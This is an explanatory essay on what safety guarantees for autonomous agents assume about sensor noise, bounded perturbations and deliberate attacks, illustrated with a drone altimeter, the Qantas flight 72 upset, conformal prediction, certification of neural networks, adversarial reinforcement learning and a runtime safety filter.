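# Sensor noise, worst-case perturbations and deliberate deception: what safety guarantees for deployed agents cover

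## What a safety guarantee assumes about an agent's observations

A safety guarantee for an agent is a proof or systematic test result showing that the agent will stay out of a defined set of harmful situations. An agent here is anything that acts on information about its surroundings, such as a drone, a driverless car, a program that shifts load between the cells of a mobile phone network, or an assistant built on a language model. Control engineers have worked on such guarantees for decades. Machine-learning researchers took up a related problem once it became clear that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it.

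An agent acts only on its observations, meaning whatever its sensors or inputs deliver, and these can be wrong by accident or because someone made them wrong on purpose. Every guarantee therefore includes an assumption about how the observations can differ from the truth. That assumption may take up one line in a proof, and it is easily lost in a product sheet, where the only description may be "safe under sensor noise".

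### The loop and the safe set

At any moment the world is in some true state, x. For a drone, x might be its position and speed. The agent receives an observation y and decides on an action. The action changes the state, and the new state produces the next observation. Engineers commonly write the observation as

y = h(x) + e

where h is the sensor mapping (the reading that a perfect sensor would give in state x) and e is the error.

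Even when the error e is zero, many states can produce the same reading y. LaValle's *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces* gives the example of the pad at the entrance to a parking garage, which reliably registers that a car has arrived but not what kind of car it is or how fast it came. Any error in the reading adds to this ambiguity.

Most control systems put an estimator between the observation and the decision. The estimator in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) predicts the machine's state from a model of its motion and corrects that estimate using the difference between the predicted and actual sensor readings. The controller acts on the estimate, so a bad reading can move the machine somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and the next reading is taken from there.

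Safety, in this setting, is a set S of acceptable states. A guarantee then takes one of two forms:

> For every error in D, the state stays in S.

> If the errors follow D, then with probability at least 1 − p the state stays in S for T steps.

S, p and T are fairly easy to ask about. D is the perturbation model, the stated class of errors that may make an observation differ from the truth, together with how those errors arise.

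Two papers from April 2026 could both be described as guaranteeing safety under "measurement noise", but they mean different things by the phrase and offer different guarantees. Both build safety filters, which adjust a controller's commands as little as possible while keeping the system in S. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (Zhao, Cai and Yin, 2026) assumes random errors, independent of one another, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around zero. It aims for safety with at least a chosen probability over a finite number of steps. Van Wijk and colleagues allow any errors up to a fixed size and prove safety with certainty. However, they leave out disturbances to the motion itself, so their model of how the machine moves has to be right.

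### Four choices inside D

Defining D requires deciding which errors are possible, whether they are random or chosen, what the chooser knows and when, and which channels the errors can enter through. Papers don't always state all four decisions, but their proofs still depend on them.

Safety guarantees usually limit the possible errors by size, and the size of several errors taken together is measured with a norm. Suppose a drone has four altimeters with errors of 0.3, −0.4, 0 and 0 metres. The largest error, ignoring sign, is 0.4, which is the L∞ ("L-infinity") norm. Squaring the errors, adding them and taking the square root gives 0.5, the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The number of nonzero errors is 2, which the literature calls the L0 norm, although it isn't strictly a norm. If the errors are instead 5, 0, 0 and 0, the L∞ and L2 norms both rise to 5, while the L0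 norm falls to 1. A guarantee for errors of at most 0.5 m on each altimeter therefore covers the first set of readings but not the second, while a guarantee against one corrupted altimeter covers only the second.

For images, an L∞ limit means that no pixel may change by more than a set amount. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend such limits as well defined and good for principled work, but admit that they match real threats poorly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give an example of this mismatch in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture, or film a television screen, to get past software that looks for copyrighted video. This changes the pixel values enormously, but viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. Such an attacker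 has to preserve the content but doesn't need to keep the pixel changes small.

Probability is useful when sensor errors are random, but not when an adversary chooses them. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, explains that a random error has a rate, from which an engineer can compute a risk, while an adversary's error has none. LaValle shows why rates matter with a detector that sometimes fires when nothing is there and sometimes misses what is. If we know only that both mistakes are possible, the detector's output is worthless, because either reading is compatible with every state of the world. If we also know how probable each mistake is, the detector may be useful. Random tests, however, are a poor way to find rare faults, whereas an opponent who knows where a fault lies needs only one attempt. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests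 have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in a billion.

An error can be malicious without being "chosen" in the relevant sense. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker whose method ignores the defender's model just defines another distribution of inputs, from which the defender can collect samples and retrain. Errors that depend on the agent's own weaknesses are harder to handle, and the defender is much better off against them if the attacker has to commit first.

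The harm an opponent can do with a fixed number of errors depends on what the opponent knows when choosing them. Coding theory, the study of reliable communication over unreliable channels, measures this effect unusually cleanly. In *The Capacity of Online (Causal) q-ary Error-Erasure Channels*, Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2016) compare opponents who may corrupt the same share of a transmission but see different amounts of it. If a quarter of the bits are flipped at random, the best achievable rate is 1 − H(1/4), or about 0.19 bits of message for each bit sent, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The rate is the same if an opponent picks the flips knowing the code but not the message in transit. If the opponent sees each bit as it is sent and must decide immediately whether to flip it, the rate falls to zero. An opponent who sees the bits only after a delay, even one that is a small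 fraction of the message's length, does no more harm than random noise. The number of errors is the same in all these cases, so the whole loss comes from the opponent knowing the current bit.

Security researchers in control engineering describe an attacker's knowledge more coarsely. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) classify attackers by how well they know the system's model, which data they can read and which they can alter. Replaying old sensor data requires no knowledge of the model, whereas what they call a covert attack requires full knowledge. A description of an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and limits is called a threat model. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* that much of the field assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the plant, the controller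 and the alarm threshold. They accept that this is often unrealistic but keep it as a worst-case benchmark.

The remaining choice is which sensors the attacker can alter. Anand and colleagues model the attack as a term separate from the noise and assign each sensor a 1 if the attacker can alter its data and a 0 otherwise. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) lets the altered readings take any value and follow any pattern over time, and assumes only a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls. A survey, *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), calls this limit the only practical assumption, because the sensors of a large plant are far apart and attackers have limited means. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) also assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays the same over time, which is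 realistic if taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimator.

Some attacks need no access to any channel. Al-Eryani describes phone owners who deliberately create poor radio conditions and let their handsets report those conditions accurately. Every authentication check passes because nobody has forged anything. In the notation above, e is zero and the attacker has changed x.

### Five kinds of perturbation model

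Most guarantees, and most attacks on them, fall under one of five descriptions.

*Random noise* means errors drawn from a probability distribution that does not depend on what would harm the agent. A *bounded perturbation* is any error up to a stated size, and the proof must cover the most harmful one. *Sparse corruption* means errors of any size, but only in a limited number of sensors.

*Semantic manipulation* changes what the observation depicts or says, however large or small the numerical change. For example, a camera with no fault can accurately record a counterfeit road sign. A *strategic adversary* studies the agent and chooses inputs, often over many steps, to make it fail.

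The descriptions overlap. A strategic adversary may keep its changes within a size limit, tamper with two sensors out of twenty, or write a persuasive lie. A fault, meaning an unintended malfunction, can also have the same mathematical description as an attack. Teixeira and colleagues use the same term in their equations for a fault in a physical system and for a physical attack on it, such as pumping water out of an irrigation system, because both affect the system in the same way.

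### One altimeter, two guarantees

Suppose a drone with a single altimeter crosses a flat roof, and its controller holds the reading at exactly 0.5 m. S is every true height above zero. The dangerous errors are readings that are too high, because if the altimeter overstates the height by e metres, the true height is 0.5 − e metres.

The first model treats the errors as Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The drone hits the roof only if an error exceeds five standard deviations in one particular direction, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million for a single reading. At ten readings a second, an hour's flight contains 36,000 readings, and if their errors are independent, the chance of at least one that large is about 1 in 100. A real drone would smooth its readings, so a single outlier would probably not cause a crash. Even so, a probability is hard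 to use without a time span, because the chance of a large error grows with the number of readings.

If the errors never exceed 0.3 m, the clearance is at least 0.2 m on every reading, however long the drone flies. This holds even if an adversary chooses the errors.

Then an attacker spoofs the altimeter by feeding it a false signal that adds 5 m to every reading. When the drone is 0.5 m above the roof, the altimeter reads 5.5 m. The controller lowers the drone to bring the reading back to 0.5 m, but the drone would have to be 4.5 m below the roof's surface to produce that reading, so it crashes into the roof.

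Both proofs are still valid even though the drone was destroyed, because each guarantee depends on a condition that was not met. The first assumes errors of at most 0.3 m, and this error was 5 m. The second assumes errors drawn from a particular bell curve, and this error came from a transmitter.

A smaller spoofed overstatement, of 0.6 m, is also enough to hit the roof. The Gaussian model predicts an error that large about once in a billion readings, but the attacker produces one every time. An error can therefore be possible under the assumed noise and still fall outside the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on how often such errors occur.

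A safety guarantee can state its assumptions about sensor error briefly. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, includes a simulated drone with two position sensors. Each sensor has a contract that limits its error only under its rated conditions, which are adequate reception for the satellite receiver and low horizontal wind for the camera-based sensor. A buyer can check those conditions against the place where the drone will fly. The buyer can also see that adequate reception doesn't rule out spoofing, since a forged satellite signal may arrive with excellent reception. Anyone worried about spoofing would want another condition in the contract.

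Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could fairly contradict the defence's claim. They also hold that an attack from outside the stated model "is not a break of the defense", however useful it is to know about. This is a fair rule for judging research, but it is less comforting to an operator. Gruss, in *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, points out that a model can safely differ from reality only if it errs on the pessimistic side and there is no adversary. An adversary can "just step outside the threat model" and attack in some other way. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a similar concern about certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation in a stated class changes the output for a given input. They worry that people who see the word "guaranteed" may feel no need for other protection.

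Unless D, the set of sensor errors covered, is specified, "guaranteed safe under sensor noise" strictly means only that the agent is safe for some D. That is true of almost any agent that works when its sensors do. Even a carelessly designed controller will qualify if D contains only negligible errors. The phrase becomes informative once the reader knows which errors D includes and whether a guarantee against one kind of error gives any protection against another.

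## Random noise and accidental faults: guarantees stated as probabilities

To give a guarantee against random noise, an engineer calculates the chance of an accident from a probability distribution for the sensor errors. The engineer decides which errors would cause harm, finds their probability from the distribution and adds it up over the time the agent will run.

For the drone that crosses a roof at 0.5 m, with altimeter noise of standard deviation 0.1 m, adding the chances for each of an hour's 36,000 readings gives the 1% found earlier. That sum is an upper limit even if the errors depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances (the union bound).

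The result depends heavily on the assumed noise distribution. If the standard deviation is actually 0.12 m, a fifth more than assumed, an error of 0.5 m is only 4.2 standard deviations out, and the hourly bound rises from 1% to about 56%.

### The Kalman filter and its alarm

Real drones rarely act on single readings. Many use a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction from a model of the drone's motion. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) gives a standard set of assumptions for the filter, under which the motion follows a known linear model. The sensor errors and the random disturbances to the motion are also assumed to be Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a known spread, and each is independent of the ones before it.

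The filter repeats three steps. Suppose the drone is hovering.

1. *Predict.* The model takes the last estimate and the latest command and predicts a height of 0.50 m. The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.05 m, because gusts may have moved the drone.
2. *Compare.* The altimeter reads 0.60 m. The residual, meaning the reading minus the predicted reading, is 0.10 m.
3. *Correct.* The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The lecture slides *801 Kalman Filter* (2019) give the fraction, called the gain, as K = P / (P + r), where P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction and r is the variance of the sensor. Here K = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.52 m.

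After the correction, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.045 m, less than half that of a raw reading. If the controller now holds the estimate at 0.5 m, hitting the roof takes an error of eleven standard deviations, and the hourly bound falls from 1% to roughly 1 in 10²⁴. That bound is correct for the assumed noise, but it shouldn't be taken literally, because the chance that the altimeter breaks, or that the noise isn't Gaussian that far out, is far larger.

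The filter also calculates its uncertainty from the assumed noise levels, without using the readings. Suppose the altimeter develops a fault and reads 0.2 m too high from then on. Each correction closes a fifth of the gap between the estimate and the false readings, so after ten readings, or one second, the estimate is about 0.18 m too high. The standard deviation the filter calculates is still 0.045 m. Averaging doesn't remove the error caused by the fault, because that error is neither independent from one reading to the next nor centred on zero.

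Engineers look for such faults by testing the residuals. Bai and colleagues explain that, under the assumptions above, the residuals are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a known variance. For the drone, this variance is P + r = 0.0125. Squaring a residual and dividing by the variance gives a score that follows the chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a squared standard Gaussian value. (With several sensors, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces the single variance.) For one altimeter, the score exceeds 10.8 about once in 1,000 readings, so an alarm with that threshold goes off when a residual is larger than about 0.37 m in either direction. At ten readings a second, this would still produce about 36 false alarms an hour. Designers therefore set the threshold higher or add up the scores from several readings.

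A spoofed jump of 5 m scores 2,000 and sets off the alarm immediately, although a drone with only one altimeter then has no backup. The constant 0.2 m fault is much harder to detect because it adds only about 3 to the score at first, then less and less as the estimate drifts towards the false readings. An attacker can also try to stay hard to detect, and Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess.

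### Three sensors and a vote

The usual protection against a broken sensor is to carry three and use the middle reading. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong in any given hour. One wrong sensor can't do much harm, since the middle value will still come from a good sensor or lie between a good one and the bad one. The vote fails only if at least two are wrong. If failures are independent, the chance of that is

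3 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 3 in 100 million per hour,

where the 3 counts the possible pairs. That is more than 3,000 times better than a single sensor, and slightly pessimistic, because two broken sensors outvote the good one only if they err in the same direction.

Squaring the probability is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a single cause, such as ice, disables two sensors together once in a million hours. The failure rate of the vote then rises to about 1 in a million, over thirty times the first figure. Nearly all of these failures come from the shared cause, so making each sensor more reliable would hardly help.

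If one party controls two of the sensors, it can make the vote fail at will. The two false readings will also agree, whereas readings from random faults agree only by chance. The number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate then depends on how many sensors it has, not on the 1 in 10,000 figure.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that a single faulty unit out of three had led the flight computers to put the nose down (*In-flight upset*, 2011).

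Each of the three units supplied the computers with air data, including the angle of attack, the angle at which oncoming air meets the wing. Too high an angle stalls the wing, so the computers lower the nose if they calculate an excessive angle. About two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began sending brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes, and labelling them as valid. The other two units worked normally throughout.

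For most quantities the computers used the middle of the three values. They treated angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, where a sideways slip could mislead both and let them outvote a correct sensor 1. On a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, an earlier version of the software had rejected unit 1 when it was right and the other two were temporarily wrong. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the redesign introduced the flaw that caused the accident.

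The new version averaged the values from units 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change. If either value strayed too far from the median of the three units' values, the computer ignored both and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. It then accepted the next pair of values for one sample without comparing them with the third unit's value or limiting the change. A separate check rejected any unit that stayed wrong for more than a second.

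This method handled a sudden shift, a steady drift or a single spike. It failed if one short spike started the 1.2-second hold and another was present when the hold ended. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with a second spike of 50.6° from unit 1 and a correct value of 2.3° from unit 2. The computer averaged the two values to about 26° and commanded almost the largest nose-down movement it could. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

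In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen a dive of this kind only if two units failed at once, which it estimated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The company told the ATSB that it had assumed the algorithm could handle any problem in a single unit. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the assessment or the system specification. Airbus also knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. Two isolated spikes would hardly ever fall 1.2 seconds apart, but a unit that sends spikes continually has many chances to produce that pattern.

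The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The ATSB converted this to a rate below 3.6 per 100 million flight hours, which was within the certification guidance for an event of this severity. But a rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. If such events arrive at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 20 per 100 million flight hours, and the upper end is outside the guidance.

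Flight 72 was an accident. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, but it never established what caused this. If someone had been able to choose when the spikes occurred, two would have been enough. The 28 million hours would not have measured this danger, because they measured how often a broken unit produced the pattern by chance. That person would first have needed a way to alter the output of a unit inside an airliner. This is a real obstacle, but it is separate from the rarity of the pattern, and fault records can't measure it. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

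### "Rare under noise, therefore safe"

The reasoning behind guarantees of this type has four premises:

1. The agent comes to harm only if the sensor errors form one of a known set of harmful patterns.
2. Under the assumed noise, the chance of any of these patterns is at most p per hour.
3. The errors in service follow the assumed noise.
4. A chance of p per hour is low enough to accept.

If all four conditions are true, the agent is acceptably safe. The bound on p is mostly mathematics and the acceptable level is a matter of policy, so most of the difficulty is in listing the harmful patterns and matching the assumed noise to real errors.

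The list was incomplete for flight 72. Engineers argue that no test programme can try every sequence of inputs to a complex system, and the ATSB agreed. But it added that systematically testing this small algorithm with every type of input in each mode, and especially at the switch between modes, would probably have found the flaw. Such testing is feasible for a few lines of safety-critical logic, but not for an entire flight control system.

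Correlated faults are the most familiar way real errors depart from the assumed noise. The ATSB knew of three occasions in over 128 million hours of operation when a unit of this model had produced such spikes, and two of them involved the same unit. If all of the more than 8,000 units in service were equally prone to the fault, the chance of such a repeat would be less than one in a thousand. The ATSB thought that probably only a few units were susceptible, in which case the average rate was far too low for those units and too high for the rest.

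The usual remedy is to make the backups different from one another. The A330's designers put the computers in separate places. Each computer has two channels that check each other, and a different team wrote the software for each channel. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. After the first dive, another computer took over, and two and a half minutes later it commanded the second, milder dive.

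Heavy tails, meaning that large errors are more common than a Gaussian curve predicts, are harder to notice. Suppose that one altimeter reading in 100,000 comes from a curve ten times as wide as the curve for the rest. The overall standard deviation rises only from 0.1 m to 0.10005 m, so an engineer who checks only the spread will see nothing wrong. Yet the bound for the unfiltered drone rises from about 1% an hour to 12%. Engineers can assume a wider curve than their data suggest, which requires larger safety margins, or reject readings that are physically implausible. The ATSB said that range checks and limits on the rate of change were among the features that could have prevented the flight 72 dive or reduced its effect, but warned that extra features add complexity and new ways to fail. Mike Walker, who led the investigation, likewise says in Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*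 that computers have made flying safer but a more complex design can carry more risk.

Conditions also change. The faulty unit was a new model developed for the A330 and A340, so experience with older units was of limited use in predicting how it would fail. One answer is to state the conditions under which a sensor's error figures apply, as *ScenicProver* does for satellite reception and wind in its simulated drone example. Another is to rely on the service record, which, unlike a calculation, includes whatever correlations, heavy tails and unlisted failures actually occurred. But this record accumulates slowly, and only after the agent has been deployed. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without one, and the A330 and A340 took some 17 years to fly 28 million hours. A figure as small as one in a billion therefore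 has to come from multiplying larger probabilities together, which again assumes that the failures are independent.

### When the sensor is a neural network

An altimeter's noise can plausibly be modeled with a bell curve. But the errors of a neural network that estimates a car's position from camera images depend on the light, the scene and the network's training, and nobody can specify their distribution in advance. Much recent work uses conformal prediction, which ranks measured errors instead of assuming a distribution for them.

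One way to bound the error in a future run is to run the system N times, record the largest error in each run and sort these values from smallest to largest. For 95% confidence, the bound is the value in position 0.95 × (N + 1), rounded up, which is the 1,426th value for 1,500 runs. The largest error in the next run will stay at or below this bound with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is because the next run is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The errors need not be Gaussian and can have heavy tails.

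Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) turn such bounds into a safety guarantee in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Because a network may be accurate in some states and inaccurate in others, they divide the possible states into regions and find a separate error bound for each. They then compute every state the machine could reach if the network's errors stayed within those bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, the machine is safe with at least the chosen probability.

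The older approach bounds the error at each time step separately. Over 90 steps, an overall 95% guarantee requires about 99.94% confidence at every step, which makes the bounds very loose. Treating a whole run as one data point avoids this problem. Geng and colleagues allow errors within a run to be correlated in any way. A sensor that stays wrong for a whole run, like the altimeter with the constant 0.2 m fault, counts as one bad run.

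They tested the method on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, with a network estimating its position from blurred images. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 94.7% to 96.1% of the time, depending on the settings, as expected for a 95% guarantee. With seven regions, the range of reachable positions was about a fifth smaller than under the best competing method, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48.

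The guarantee held even though the network had not trained on blurred images, but the calibration and test runs came from the same blurred simulation. A change after calibration, such as fog or a new controller that takes the car to different places, would break exchangeability.

Other methods protect the agent while it runs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield, a monitor that restricts an agent's actions, and illustrates it with a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. For each observation, conformal prediction produces a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. Because the probability applies to each observation separately, the chance that at least one set will miss the true state grows with the length of the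 journey, as it did for the altimeter. A miss does not necessarily cause an accident, because the action may still be safe.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which bound a network's outputs instead of giving a probability. A contract is a simpler description of the network that includes all its outputs under at least some operating conditions. If a car stays in its lane for every output the contract allows, it also stays in its lane with the real network under those conditions.

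Conformal guarantees are also far weaker than the probabilities used in aviation. A 95% guarantee allows one run in twenty to leave the computed bounds. Stronger guarantees require more data. The method needs at least 19 runs to give a finite bound at 95% confidence, and about a billion for a failure chance of one in a billion. If an opponent chooses the conditions of the next run after studying the network, that run is no longer exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the guarantee no longer applies, no matter how many earlier runs there were.

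## Worst-case perturbations of limited size

A guarantee against bounded perturbations does without probabilities. It comes in two versions:

> No error of size at most ε changes the agent's output.

> No error of size at most ε takes the state out of S.

The symbol ε (epsilon) stands for the size limit, measured in a stated norm. As with the 0.3 m limit on the drone's altimeter, the guarantee covers any error within this limit, even one that an adversary chooses, but it does not cover larger errors.

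Control engineers developed the version about the safe set S. They treat wind, friction and other disturbances as the opponent in a game. The controller picks a command to keep the machine in S, and the disturbance then does the most harm its limits allow. A state counts as safe if the controller can keep the machine in S from there. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) takes the equation for this game from a 1954 report by Rufus Isaacs. The limits are usually physical quantities that engineers can measure, such as the maximum gust speed.

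The version about the output comes from machine learning. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that slightly altered inputs, now known as adversarial examples, could fool accurate image classifiers. Mangal, Leino and colleagues recount in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that researchers originally limited the size of the changes so that people wouldn't notice them. A model F is "ε-locally robust" at an input x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x, and a certificate is a proof of this for one particular x. Here ε represents the limits of human eyesight, which have little to do with what an attacker can physically do.

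### Interval bound propagation

Nobody can test every possible error, because there are infinitely many. Interval bound propagation avoids the problem by sending ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

Suppose a drone uses a tiny network to decide whether to descend. The inputs are two height readings in metres, a from an altimeter and b from a camera. Two neurons process them, and a final step combines the results:

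n₁ = max(0, a + b)

n₂ = max(0, a − b)

score = n₁ − n₂ − 0.7

The drone descends if the score is positive. With a = 1.0 and b = 0.6, the neurons give 1.6 and 0.4, so the score is 0.5 and the drone descends. Now let each reading be wrong by up to 0.1 m.

1. The altimeter value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the camera value between 0.5 and 0.7.
2. Then n₁ lies between 1.4 and 1.8, and n₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. (If a range extended below zero, the max would cut it off there.)
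3. The lowest possible score combines the smallest n₁ with the largest n₂, which gives 1.4 − 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.1.

The score stays positive, so this input has a certificate for ε = 0.1.

With errors of up to 0.15 m, the same calculation gives a lowest score of −0.1, and the method can't issue a certificate. Yet no error of that size would stop the descent, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists. The score could reach −0.1 only if the altimeter read low for the first neuron and high for the second at the same time. As long as both sums are positive, the altimeter value cancels out and the score is 2b − 0.7. The drone therefore descends whenever b is above 0.35, and the true limit on the error is 0.25 m.

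Finding the true limit is easy with two neurons but NP-complete for networks in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which leading tools needed up to five minutes per input to settle 80% of cases on a small image network. Interval bound propagation needs only one pass through the network, but the excess width of its bounds accumulates from layer to layer. Convex relaxation accounts for how the neurons vary together, so it usually gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight. Even so, Cullen and colleagues consider both interval bound propagation and convex relaxation infeasible for complex models or high-dimensional data.

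### From one decision to a sequence

A classifier's certificate covers one decision, while an agent makes thousands, and each one affects what it observes next. If every action in a run has a certificate, the attacker can't change the run. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) certified every action of an agent playing the video game Pong against changes of up to one brightness step in 255 to each pixel, which guaranteed its perfect score of 21. In a harder game, RoadRunner, they could certify only 47.5% of the actions. A single changed action can change the rest of the game, so they think a certified total reward is out of reach for most tasks.

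To study such tasks, they defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary that shows the agent a state ν(s) in place of the true state s. ν(s) must come from a set B(s), typically the states within ε of s. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. Their analysis assumes that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

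Their smallest example has three states and two actions, A and B. In state 1, B earns one point and leads to state 2, while A earns nothing and leaves the agent in state 1. In states 2 and 3, A earns one point and moves the agent between the two, while B earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100. An agent that sees the true state achieves this by choosing B in state 1 and A in states 2 and 3.

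If the adversary can show the agent any state, it shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise. The agent then always picks the wrong action and earns nothing. An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin earns 50 from every starting state, because the adversary can't influence its choices. An agent that always picks A earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1.

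No policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best from every state in this example. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always choose A in those states. If it ever does anything else on seeing state 1, the adversary can show it state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3 and make it lose points. So the designer has to decide which states to protect. The designer also cannot rely on fixed rules alone, because each one does worse than the coin toss from at least one of the three states. In an ordinary Markov decision process, there is always a fixed rule that does at least as well as any random one from every state.

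Li, Zhang and colleagues reply in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) that such cases are unusual. If no allowed perturbation changes which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack, and it needs no randomness. They argue that almost no states in complex tasks violate this condition. This is more encouraging for average performance than for safety, because the states where a small error changes the right action include those next to a hazard, and an adversary would try to steer the agent there.

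Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward an attack can cost. If V is the expected total reward without an adversary and Ṽ the total under the worst one, then from any starting state

V − Ṽ ≤ 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × R × δ

where R is the largest reward for a single step, ignoring its sign, and δ is the most that an allowed perturbation can shift the probabilities of the agent's actions. For the coin-tossing agent δ is zero, so the bound correctly gives a loss of zero. Otherwise it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of R × δ is about 19,800. In the three-state example no agent can lose more than 100 points, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.005, or half a percentage point.

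The formula has been more useful as a reason to penalise large values of δ during training. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a simulated human figure learning to walk. An ordinary agent scored about 5,270 without an attack and 880 under the strongest attack they tried. The agent trained with the penalty scored about 6,620 without an attack and 6,070 under the strongest one.

Those scores under attack are test results, and a better attack can lower them. When an agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is a Markov decision process, so an attacker can train an adversary just as one trains an agent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained one to attack a simulated four-legged robot. The best earlier attack had cut an ordinary agent's score from about 5,690 to 270. The trained adversary, within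 the same ε, made the robot walk backwards and score −870. An agent trained with the penalty scored about 2,510 against the trained adversary, compared with 3,410 under the best earlier attack.

Agents without neural networks can have the same weakness. The 2021 paper includes an agent on a small grid that follows an exactly computed optimal policy. An adversary could repeatedly drive it into a trap by shifting its reported position by one cell. A policy that used the history of observations almost cancelled the effect, but the researchers had computed it for that one fixed adversary.

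### GUARDIAN: from a pixel bound to a safe command

An agent can stay safe even if an attack changes its actions. GUARDIAN, a safety filter for machines that estimate their state with a neural network, uses this fact by combining the control engineers' game with bounds on the network's output.

Before deployment, the designers solve the game by working backwards from the last step:

Vₖ(x) = min( c(x), maxᵤ min_d Vₖ₊₁(next state) )

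Here c(x) is the distance from state x to the edge of S (negative outside S), u is the controller's command, and d is the disturbance. If the final value V(x) is at least zero, some strategy keeps the machine in S from x onwards despite any disturbance within the limits.

While the machine runs, the filter repeats these steps:

1. It receives an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε in each pixel, so the true image lies within ε of this one.
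2. A verification tool computes upper and lower bounds on the state estimates that the network could produce from any image in that range.
3. The filter widens these bounds by the network's own maximum error on unaltered images. The resulting box of possible states must contain the true one.
4. It tests the controller's proposed command against every state in the box and every allowed disturbance. If the worst V is at least zero, the command goes through. Otherwise the filter substitutes the command with the best worst case.

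Rober and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in a state where V is at least zero will always stay in such states if two conditions hold. First, near the edge of S, a single direction of control must be safe for all nearby states. Second, the box must be small enough. If a taxiing aircraft could be at either the left or the right edge of the runway, for example, no steering command would be safe for both. Designers can check the first condition before deployment, but the filter has to check the second as it runs.

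In a simulation, an attack with ε = 0.021 steered such an aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but with GUARDIAN it stayed on. At one point the box extended beyond the runway's edge, and the filter applied the hardest possible right turn, which was safe for every position the aircraft could really have been in. All 100,000 sampled trajectories also stayed on the runway. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for a controller that acts ten times a second, but the images were only 8 by 16 pixels.

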